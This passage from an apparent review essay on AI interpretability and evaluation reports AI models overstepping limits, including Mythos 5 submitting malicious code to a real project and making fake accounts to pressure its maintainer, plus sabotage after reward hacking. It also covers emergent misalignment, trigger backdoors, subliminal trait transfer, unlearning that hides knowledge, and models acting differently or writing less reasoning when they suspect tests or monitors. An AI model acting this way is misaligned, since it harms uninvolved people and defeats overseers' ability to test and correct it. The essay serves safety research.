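The parts of this model communicate through the residual stream, a list of 256 numbers that each part can read from and add to. Each word fragment adds to the stream along one direction, and the score for each possible output is read along another. The strength of the direct connection between them, called a virtual weight, depends on how far the first direction extends along the second. Thousands of directions can't all be at right angles in 256 dimensions, so almost every pair has some connection, whether or not it is useful. The three features that shared two dimensions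 in the earlier example had the same problem. Turner and colleagues call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

Their main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which appears in the training text because some academic titles are in capitals. The model correctly predicts "E" after the fragment "IN". But the largest direct connection from "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

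The model's output is the sum of contributions from three paths: directly from the current fragment and its position, through the attention layer, and through the MLP, which holds the neurons. Each path gives its highest score to a different wrong continuation, but all three score the correct one, "E", fairly highly, so it has the highest total. The continuations in the table are real, but the scores are invented.

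| Path | E | Mrs | ely | ATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| MLP | 3 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 9 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

A researcher who examined any one path alone would predict the wrong ending.

To identify interference, Turner and colleagues measured two things about a virtual weight. Its helpfulness is how much the model's loss rises when they remove it. This is accurate but expensive to calculate, so they also used a cheaper measure, effectiveness, which estimates how much the weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse:

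effectiveness = ½ × average of Varₚ(*a*).

Here *a* lists the amounts the weight adds to the score of each possible next fragment, and Varₚ(*a*) is the variance of those amounts when each fragment counts in proportion to its probability *p*. A large change to the score of a very unlikely fragment therefore adds almost nothing to the variance. If a weight adds 2 to the score of a fragment with a one-in-a-million chance, its effectiveness on that input is about 0.000002. If it adds 0.5 to the score of a fragment with a 20% chance, its effectiveness is 0.02, which is 10,000 times as large.

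Helpful and harmful weights were scattered across the whole range of sizes, so researchers can't find the important connections just by looking for the largest. Effectiveness was a better guide, because the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, though those in the middle of the effectiveness range were a mix of helpful and harmful.

Turner and colleagues had hoped to delete the interference and interpret what was left. Written out in full, the model has about 331 million virtual weights. Deleting the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01, and deleting 85%, which leaves about 50 million, raised it by less than 0.1. By their estimate, keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take about 2.4% of the virtual weights, or 8 million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. They suspect that better units would give a simpler description,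 because the same model can look dense in one set of units and sparse in another. For example, grouping word fragments by language or part of speech might replace many connections with a few.

Nobody disputes what "IN" and "utions" are, since both are pieces of text, so badly chosen features can't explain the connection from one to the other. Readable parts can therefore have misleading connections, which is a problem for anyone hoping to rule out bad behaviour by inspecting a complete list of features. In the loan-screening example, researchers wanted to find no connection from an applicant's religion to the decision. If features share space the way these fragments do, there will almost always be some connection, and the researchers would have to show that it never matters.

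Ordinary data can't fully establish that a network's mechanisms are separate. Anthropic's researchers found that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of word fragments because the two features each one joined were never active together, but an unusual prompt might activate both.

### Two tasks in the same neurons

A network whose neurons each contribute to several functions might still use separate mechanisms for those functions. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested for this separation with a method from neuroscience. When damage to one brain region impairs face recognition but not reading, and damage to another region does the reverse, neuroscientists call this a double dissociation and treat it as strong evidence that the two abilities rely on separable mechanisms.

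For a network, researchers remove one candidate part at a time and score the result as

max(min(*S*₁, *S*₂) − max(*C*₁, *C*₂), 0).

*S*₁ and *S*₂ are the drops in accuracy on the tasks that each removal should damage, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the drops on the tasks that each should spare. Suppose removing the first part lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points on task 1 and 10 on task 2, while removing the second lowers it by 50 on task 2 and 5 on task 1. The score is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40, whereas a perfect separation would approach 1. The score is strict because it subtracts the larger side effect from the smaller intended effect.

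Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 11 simple tasks. Each network had 256 neurons and fed its activations back into itself at each time step. Some networks used the softplus activation function, whose output is never negative, and others used tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1. In one task, the network had to respond in the opposite direction to a stimulus. In another, it had to report which of two stimuli was stronger. The table gives the scores for separating these two tasks.

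| How the researchers divided the activations | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Into groups of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Into directions at right angles, after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Into directions at any angle, after a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Searching for a better way to group the neurons in the tanh networks raised the score only to 0.08.

Rotation can help when two tasks use the same neurons. Suppose task 1 depends on the sum of two neurons' activations and task 2 on their difference. Removing either neuron damages both tasks, but removing the sum and keeping the difference damages only task 1. The general linear map also allows directions that aren't at right angles, with a limit on how unevenly it can stretch the space.

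A flexible enough method might find separate parts in anything, so Saha and colleagues compared theirs with controls. In networks trained to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, the fitted maps scored 0.26 on average. Random maps with the same amount of stretching scored about 0.001, and maps fitted to shuffled answers scored 0.01. Comparing two stimuli at once and comparing them after a delay require much of the same computation, so the method should find little separation between those tasks, and no version scored above about 0.05 on that pair.

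This is good evidence that a network can have separate mechanisms without having specialised neurons. But the researchers chose the tasks in advance and fitted the map using labelled examples of each, which someone looking for a hidden aim wouldn't have. The abilities that matter for safety may also overlap, as the two comparison tasks did. If manipulation relies on the same concepts as good teaching, for example, there may be no part that developers could remove to prevent it without making the model a worse teacher.

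Saha and colleagues also studied image and language models, but without removing anything. In one image model, they fitted one set of directions to the content of pictures and another to their artistic style. They then used each set to find the pictures closest to a given picture. The nearest neighbours by style shared the picture's style 16 times as often as the nearest neighbours by content. When they could only sort neurons into two groups instead, the ratio was 1.1. They found a similar separation between grammar and meaning in small language models.

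These tests show that the models store the two kinds of information along separable directions, but not that they use the two kinds separately. In the motion-and-colour networks, for example, one direction in the activations predicted the strength of the motion signal well, but deleting it changed the networks' accuracy by less than 0.5%. The networks evidently didn't depend on that direction, although they did need a larger set of directions that included motion information.

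### The return to single neurons

Groups of neurons did worst in these experiments, but other researchers were becoming more optimistic about studying neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reported that MLP neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. On a subject-verb agreement test, a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the model's behaviour.

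The dispute became much more public in October, when Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce some of that evidence. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image network in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he knows of no other published example.

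Defenders of superposition think that a network short of neurons packs unrelated features together because they rarely occur at the same time. Cammarata thinks it merges related ones instead, so that a small network has one neuron for all cars and a larger one has neurons for particular kinds. He retrained an old image model, InceptionV1, with later improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the improved version. The toy networks that had demonstrated superposition don't settle the disagreement, since their features varied independently and there were no similar ones to merge.

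A neuron in a language model like Qwen3-32B can have a positive or a negative activation, and Cammarata counts each side, or pole, separately. He preliminarily estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, by contrast, the median neuron in Anthropic's one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project at OpenAI that Cammarata had started rated only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

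The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata sees this as one job that expanded in sensible ways, but someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" might call them unrelated. The figure also changes with how many weak activations one includes. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata himself treats the 90% as a rough guide and warns against relying on it as a precise score.

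His colleagues published more detailed measurements in November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each word fragment to a few of many groups of neurons. The chosen groups together have 4,096 neurons per layer. For each fragment, they kept the 320 neurons with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

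They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons and tested the descriptions. Another model could use a description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Using a model to simulate a neuron's strong activations from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the real neuron. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion word fragments.

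A vague or mistaken description would probably fail these tests. But 95% accuracy can still mean mostly false alarms when a neuron rarely fires. If it fires on one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of passage, about 50 of every 51 passages the judge picks out will be false alarms. The descriptions work best where the neuron is most active, which is where Tigges and colleagues found most of its influence. If Bushnaq's argument about loss applies here, a 2.9% rise in loss could mean a larger drop in ability than it seems to.

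Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons contribute instead of what activates them. An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, so researchers can check which words that vector makes more likely. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and John, the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it promotes the word "John".

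In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This figure doesn't count neurons that contribute unrelated concepts at different times. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. Facts were more spread out. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represented related concepts.

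However, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found that explanations of the image model AlexNet were less complete and harder to understand when based on neurons than when based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet, which dates from 2012, lacks the architectural improvements that made InceptionV1 readable.

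In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linda Linsefors (2026) expects features to overlap in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greatest, but not in the neurons, because overlap everywhere would create too much noise. She also points out that parameter decomposition found fewer active parts in a model's MLPs than the MLPs have neurons, whereas one would expect more if the neurons were packed with extra features. If she is right, the neurons could be as clean as Cammarata believes, even though the connections between them contain the interference that Turner and colleagues measured.

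### Larger models use more neurons

The strongest challenge to the optimistic account so far is about how many neurons a model needs. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters and measured how many neurons each had to keep per word fragment to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%, the figure from Tigges and colleagues. The table gives the results for the dense families (those without a router).

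| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest model | Neurons needed per word fragment |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons per fragment. In the Gemma family, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, so the number needed per fragment still rises about twentyfold.

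For someone checking a model, the number of active neurons matters more than their share, because the number determines how many pairs might interact. A set of 14,000 neurons has about 98 million pairs, and a set of 286,000 has about 41 billion. Simon's nearly decomposable systems avoid this problem because most pairs barely affect each other, but counting active neurons doesn't show whether that is true of them.

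Defenders of decomposability can answer that researchers don't need to understand every neuron behind a prediction to understand one behaviour. The circuit for subject-verb agreement, for example, needed only about 100 neurons. This is a fair reply when researchers know which behaviour they want to explain, but it helps less with a claim that a model will never do something, because any of the remaining neurons might contribute to an exception.

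inneratom-ai raises two doubts about the original measurement as well. The model that Tigges and colleagues studied also has a shared group of neurons that is always active, and they left it untouched. Counting it, they had kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also look selective partly because the router has already sorted the text. In two other models of this kind, grouping the same word fragments with a standard clustering method made neurons look almost as selective as the router did. The researchers haven't run this check on the model in question, where the choice of group depends much less on which word fragment it is. They plan a separate study of the claim that 90% of neuron poles have one main job.

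### Readable parts and checkable parts

Both sides in this dispute use the word "monosemantic" ("having a single meaning") for several properties. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) lists five: a unit responds to a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects one concept, has a short description, plays one causal role, or can't be split further. A unit can meet one standard and fail another. The "John" neuron, for example, responds to an odd mixture of inputs but has a consistent effect on the output.

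A unit could meet all five standards and still be impossible to check on its own. Suppose a neuron detects that a message mentions a password. Its output could help the model warn users against sharing passwords in one circuit, and help it find and copy passwords in another. The description "mentions a password" is correct in both cases, so an inspector who relied on it would not know whether the model steals passwords. That depends on what other parts do with the neuron's output, and the inspector would need something like a contract that covers those parts too.

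This also explains how Saha and colleagues could find no separate groups of neurons for two tasks while Cammarata found neurons with clear functions. A neuron can have a single function that several tasks use.

Readable neurons are still useful to people who need clues rather than guarantees. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Neurons they selected using descriptions and other readings also generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

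Safety arguments usually require descriptions of a network that do more than pass tests on ordinary text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to the Goodfire essays, notes that interpretability researchers originally hoped to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations, including behaviour nobody had yet seen. Even if a description passes tests on ordinary text easily, that is little evidence that it can predict such behaviour.

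A better test would use descriptions of the parts to predict what the whole model does. One team would describe a model's neurons and their connections in ordinary text. A second team would choose unfamiliar inputs, including some that activate unusual combinations of neurons, and the first team would predict the outputs before anyone ran the model on them. Their predictions should beat those of people who had seen only the model's past behaviour, because much of what a model does is easy to guess. Researchers at OpenAI passed a small version of this test when they used a circuit to predict a model's mistakes with nested brackets, though that model had been trained to have few connections.

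Researchers could test separability by replacing many neurons at once with simulations based on the neurons' descriptions. If replacing 1,000 neurons raised the loss by roughly the sum of the small increases from replacing each one alone, that would be evidence that the descriptions remain accurate in combination. If the loss rose by 50 times that sum, the neurons would depend on one another in ways the descriptions leave out, even if each description fit its own neuron well.

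## Can a model's behaviours be tested and changed one at a time?

Evaluators can study behaviour without knowing whether single neurons have clear functions, because they only need to prompt a model and score what it does. But separate thresholds for hacking and biology, and fine-tuning aimed at a single behaviour, work as intended only if behaviours are separable. Behaviours are not separable if one tendency underlies several of them, or if changing one behaviour alters another that nobody is testing.

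### Training on bad code

The best-known evidence against this assumption comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw and doesn't mention it. They then asked the model about unrelated matters, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some recommended dangerous activities, and others argued that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

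The effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the training with secure code, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. It also disappeared when they kept the insecure code but rewrote the requests so that the user wanted it for a computer security class. The effect seems to depend on what the code implies about the assistant, since the insecure code was harmful in the original training but helpful when the user wanted it for a class.

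They also trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. It gave misaligned answers to other questions when the trigger was present but almost never when it was absent, so an evaluator who didn't know the trigger would have found very little wrong.

Other researchers have reproduced the effect with different data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up dangerous sports. The effect appeared in three families of open models, including a model with only half a billion parameters, and at rates of up to 40%. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning, rather than by copying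 bad answers written for it. The model then also began to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users.

One explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and that fine-tuning on bad examples strengthens a character who would write them. Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found support for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, and found a feature associated with morally dubious characters. Strengthening the feature made an ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better.

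A model could in principle learn the narrow rule "write insecure code" and change in no other way. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for this outcome by varying the learning schedule for one narrow set of examples. They found no strong runs in which the model learned the examples equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. They searched on one task, and a different method might still produce the narrow change.

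Zhang and colleagues also stress that the damage affects some questions much more than others. The activations that a question produced in the model before the narrow fine-tuning helped to predict how well aligned the answer would be afterwards. If that holds for other models, developers could use activations to choose which questions to ask again after each round of training.

### A trait hidden in numbers

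Developers can try to prevent emergent misalignment by removing bad examples from the training data, but they can't always tell which examples are bad. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone. The owl-loving teacher's student named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. Students of a misaligned teacher gave some misaligned answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

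The effect mostly vanished when the teacher and student started as different models. A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, suggests why. Its output on number prompts is *a* + *b*, and its score for "owl" is *b*. The teacher and student both start with both weights at 0. Raising the teacher's *b* to 1 also raises its output on number prompts to 1, and the student then trains to match that output. Both weights affect the output equally, so training raises each to 0.5. The student's score for "owl" is now half the teacher's, although it trained only on numbers. If the student were instead a different model whose score for "owl" was *a* − *b*, the same training would leave that score at 0.

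The general argument has the same form. Let *J* be the matrix that describes how the outputs on the training prompts change with each weight, and let *d* be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. The teacher's outputs then change by about *Jd*. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference from those outputs, its first step is in the direction *J*ᵀ*Jd*, and

*d* · *J*ᵀ*Jd* = ‖*Jd*‖² ≥ 0.

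A small enough step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about. If the student starts from different weights, its *J* is different and the result no longer holds. The result also doesn't predict how much of the trait a student will pick up, so researchers have to measure that.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) disputes how general subliminal learning is, attributing it to LoRA, or low-rank adaptation. This form of fine-tuning needs less computing power because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Some of the clearest cases are therefore hard to test, since the effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models when they were fine-tuned through that service. Cloud, Le and colleagues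 also produced a version of the effect without LoRA, in a small network for recognising digits. Even if the LoRA explanation is right for language models, many developers use LoRA, so they would still have to consider where their training data came from as well as what it contains.

### What unlearning leaves behind

Unlearning methods are meant to remove a trained model's knowledge of one subject and keep everything else, so they directly test whether developers can change one thing at a time. They can fail by damaging related knowledge or by hiding the unwanted knowledge without removing it.

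*Forget What Comes Next* (November 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers tried to make a model forget people's occupations but remember what they had studied. Their own method, PINT, and an older one called RMU both reduced the model's answers about occupations to near guesswork, but only PINT preserved its knowledge of what the people had studied. Tuning RMU more carefully didn't solve the problem. The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to recover the forgotten text. It recovered less after PINT than after any other method they tested, because the other methods had hidden more of the information they seemed to remove.

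In *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026), whether unlearning seemed to work depended heavily on the test. After one kind of unlearning, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters produced text that barely overlapped with the reference answers on three subjects. But a test for whether the model had seen particular text in training gave scores of 0.998 to 1.000, at least as high as before unlearning. The overlap was at most 0.11 in the original model, so its fall to nearly zero was weak evidence of forgetting.

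Unlearning can stop a model from recognising a subject in pictures while leaving it able to answer written questions about that subject. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (October 2026) compared nine unlearning methods on models that handle both pictures and text. After unlearning with RMU, one model scored only 2.5 out of 100 at recognising pictures of the subjects it was meant to forget, but still scored 84 on written questions about those subjects. An evaluator who tested only with pictures would have concluded that the method worked almost perfectly.

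Researchers disagree about what should count as removal. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (September 2026) conjectures that existing methods create an "illusion of forgetting", in which a model stops producing the information but still represents it internally. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (September 2026) counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger can bring it back while the weights stay unchanged. RMU meets that standard, although a little fine-tuning can restore some of the knowledge. The right standard depends on how people can access the model. A company that offers a model only through a chat window may only need to prevent prompts from recovering the knowledge, whereas one that publishes the weights has to assume that somebody will fine-tune them.

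### From single steps to whole networks

Even a correct test of a single ability may not predict much about what a model can do when it has to combine several. Suppose a model has to get all 32 independent steps of a task right. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it completes the task with probability 0.9^32, or about 3%. If it succeeds 99% of the time, the probability is 0.99^32, or about 72%. An evaluator who tested only the steps would see a modest improvement in an already good score, even though the model had gone from nearly always failing the task to usually completing it.

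The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has a test of about this length called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the test. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

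If every step were equally hard and each attempt ended at the first failure, averages of 22 and 16 steps would imply per-step success rates of about 97.6% and 95.3%. The models should then have completed 46% and 22% of their attempts, but they completed 30% and none. We would expect this shortfall if the later steps were harder, though ten attempts are too few to prove much, and a limited budget can also end an attempt.

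A model that can detect its mistakes and try again can do better than the simple formula predicts. If each attempt at a step succeeds 90% of the time, and the model gets up to three independent attempts, it gets through each step 99.9% of the time and completes the task 97% of the time. The ability to recover may therefore matter more than the first-attempt success rate, which many tests of small tasks measure.

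By December 2026 AISI had a much harder exercise, called Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no planted way in. The table shows the results for two OpenAI models alongside scores from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers the security company Irregular's own tests.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular's easy challenges on real software and hardware | 14% | 63% |
| Medium challenges | 15% | 30% |
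| Hard challenges | 17% | 39% |
| Elite challenges | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench, a set of longer scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Zero Energy, completed runs | None solved | All solved |

GPT-6 Astra scored about twice as high as its predecessor on the medium, hard and longer tests, but on the network exercise its predecessor never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra also succeeded in every completed run. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), AISI's chief executive had expected the exercise to last much longer. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier exercises. These tests measured what the models can do with their cyber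 safeguards off, so they don't show what a member of the public could get from the models.

Irregular also reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 small, self-contained challenges at least once. This result is not directly comparable with its 59% average on longer scenarios, because repeated attempts raise the share of challenges solved at least once. A model with a 59% chance of solving each challenge on any attempt would solve about 99% of them at least once in five attempts.

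Tests of small tasks are still useful. They are easy to run, and a model that fails nearly all of the tasks probably can't carry out an attack that depends on them. But a developer who wants to use the tests to show that a model is safe needs to know which scores on the small tasks indicate danger on the large one, and can learn that only by running the large one too. The score thresholds in the safety case template by Goemans and colleagues depend on this relationship.

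### What a model answers and what it does

In July 2026, one of AISI's own tests went wrong and exposed another gap. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who had no connection to the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts 9 runs out of 43 in which the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. According to AISI (2026), nobody was harmed.

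In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the model had simply misunderstood when it described its targets as simulated "personas". They recreated the situation just before the attack, with simulated tools and no internet connection. Models on long tasks work from a summary of what they have done so far, and the researchers added statements to that summary implying or saying that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer.

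After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 additions. After they added a section prohibiting all attacks, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The model answered direct questions correctly, so someone who tested its judgement that way would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to questions, but they lack the training details needed to check this. They also found signs of motivated reasoning. The model often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and all the bad reasons they identified favoured carrying on. For example, it treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a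 sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants.

Other models had the same problem to a lesser extent. Six of the seven the researchers compared often attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would cause real harm. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

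In a larger test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Opus 4.8 in 8%. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did, but they gave different reasons. Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles. If those obstacles were removed, GPT-5.5 might well attempt some attacks. All of this evidence comes from cybersecurity exercises, and Järviniemi and colleagues don't claim that it extends to other kinds of work.

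### Models that suspect a test

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 did much better in the larger test, but they were also more likely to recognise it as a test of alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of samples. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement is real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

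The most recent figures are higher still. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs in a test before its release. Being watched can also affect what a model writes. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning after OpenAI told them a monitor was present.

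A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. Anthropic tries to measure whether the model acts on it by looking for internal signs that awareness of a test influenced a particular choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

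Evaluations can greatly underestimate how often a model misbehaves if it behaves better when it suspects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the runs in which it doesn't suspect a test and never in the others. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluation runs, evaluators will see it misbehave in 0.4% of them. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real use, it will misbehave there 9% of the time, more than twenty times as often. Evaluators could count only the runs in which it had no suspicion, but these are just 4% of the total. They would need about 300 such runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, which means about 7,500 runs in total. Even then, the runs that raise no suspicion may be unusually short or easy.

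If instead the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, the 96% figure doesn't undermine the test results. Anthropic asks for this consistency in its written guidance for Claude. Researchers can check for it by suppressing a model's awareness of being tested, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Such experiments are more useful than further counts of how often models mention tests, although suppressing awareness could change other things too.

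### Whether a few tests could be enough

If bad conduct in one area spreads to others because the behaviours share a cause, good conduct may spread the same way. We could then learn a lot about untested behaviour from a handful of tests.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a bad general tendency, which would make it misbehave in 20% of its answers on any subject. If it gives 20 good answers about medicine, the chance that it has the tendency falls to about 0.1%, so we can also be more confident about its behaviour in finance and programming. If its behaviour in each area had a separate cause, the medical answers would not be evidence about the other two.

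The best evidence for this reply comes from attempts to reverse emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore its good conduct. Soligo, Turner and colleagues found that misaligned models trained on different kinds of bad advice had similar directions in their activations, and that removing a direction found in one model reduced misalignment in others. But these models had behaved well before they were fine-tuned on bad examples, and it may be much easier to restore good conduct than to instil it in the first place.

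There is also evidence that a model can behave well in one kind of situation and badly in another. When MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their cheating model standard safety training on chat-like prompts, it behaved well in conversations but remained misaligned on tasks where it acted as an agent. Mythos 5's behaviour in the recreated incident fits this pattern. The model that Betley and colleagues trained with a trigger had a single broad tendency, but showed it only when the trigger was present.

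A model's suspicion that it is being tested could work like that trigger. In the example of the 20 good answers, suppose a model with the bad tendency suspects a test 96% of the time and suppresses the tendency whenever it does. The 20 answers would then lower the chance that the model has the tendency only from 10% to about 9%.

Researchers could settle much of this by training good conduct in some areas and measuring it in others. For example, they could train several models to admit mistakes and refuse to fake results in conversation, then test them on long tasks with tools, in subjects the training left out. They could also choose five tests, use them to predict the results of a hundred others, and check the predictions on new models. Some of those models should have faults that other researchers deliberately confined to one subject or tied to a trigger. In ordinary models, good scores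 may go together simply because developers train for all of them at once, in which case the five tests would be less reliable on models with isolated faults, which need checking more.

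## Can hard tasks be divided without hiding errors?

If people could check every step of a model's work, they would have less need to know whether the model had a hidden fault. They come closest to this in mathematics. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs so precisely that a program called the kernel can check each step. A step may use only definitions, axioms and results that the kernel has already accepted, so the kernel can check it without considering the rest of the proof. The rules of logic guarantee that valid steps add up to a valid proof. Such a proof meets all three conditions of the decomposability assumption, even if an untrustworthy AI model wrote it.

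The method works even for enormous proofs. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) describes a Lean version of a proof that took about a hundred mathematicians several decades and fills thousands of journal pages. The Lean version has 43.1 million lines, and Lean's kernel checked every logical step. While writing it, the team found an issue in one of the published arguments and had to take another route.

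The kernel is a program, and a bug in it could let an invalid proof through. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language, mentions that Lean has had such a bug. But the more common problem is outside the kernel.

### Whether the theorem is the right one

The kernel checks that a proof establishes its formal statement, but it can't check that the statement means what a reader thinks it means. Xena gives a short version of Fermat's Last Theorem that asserts that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. This version is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

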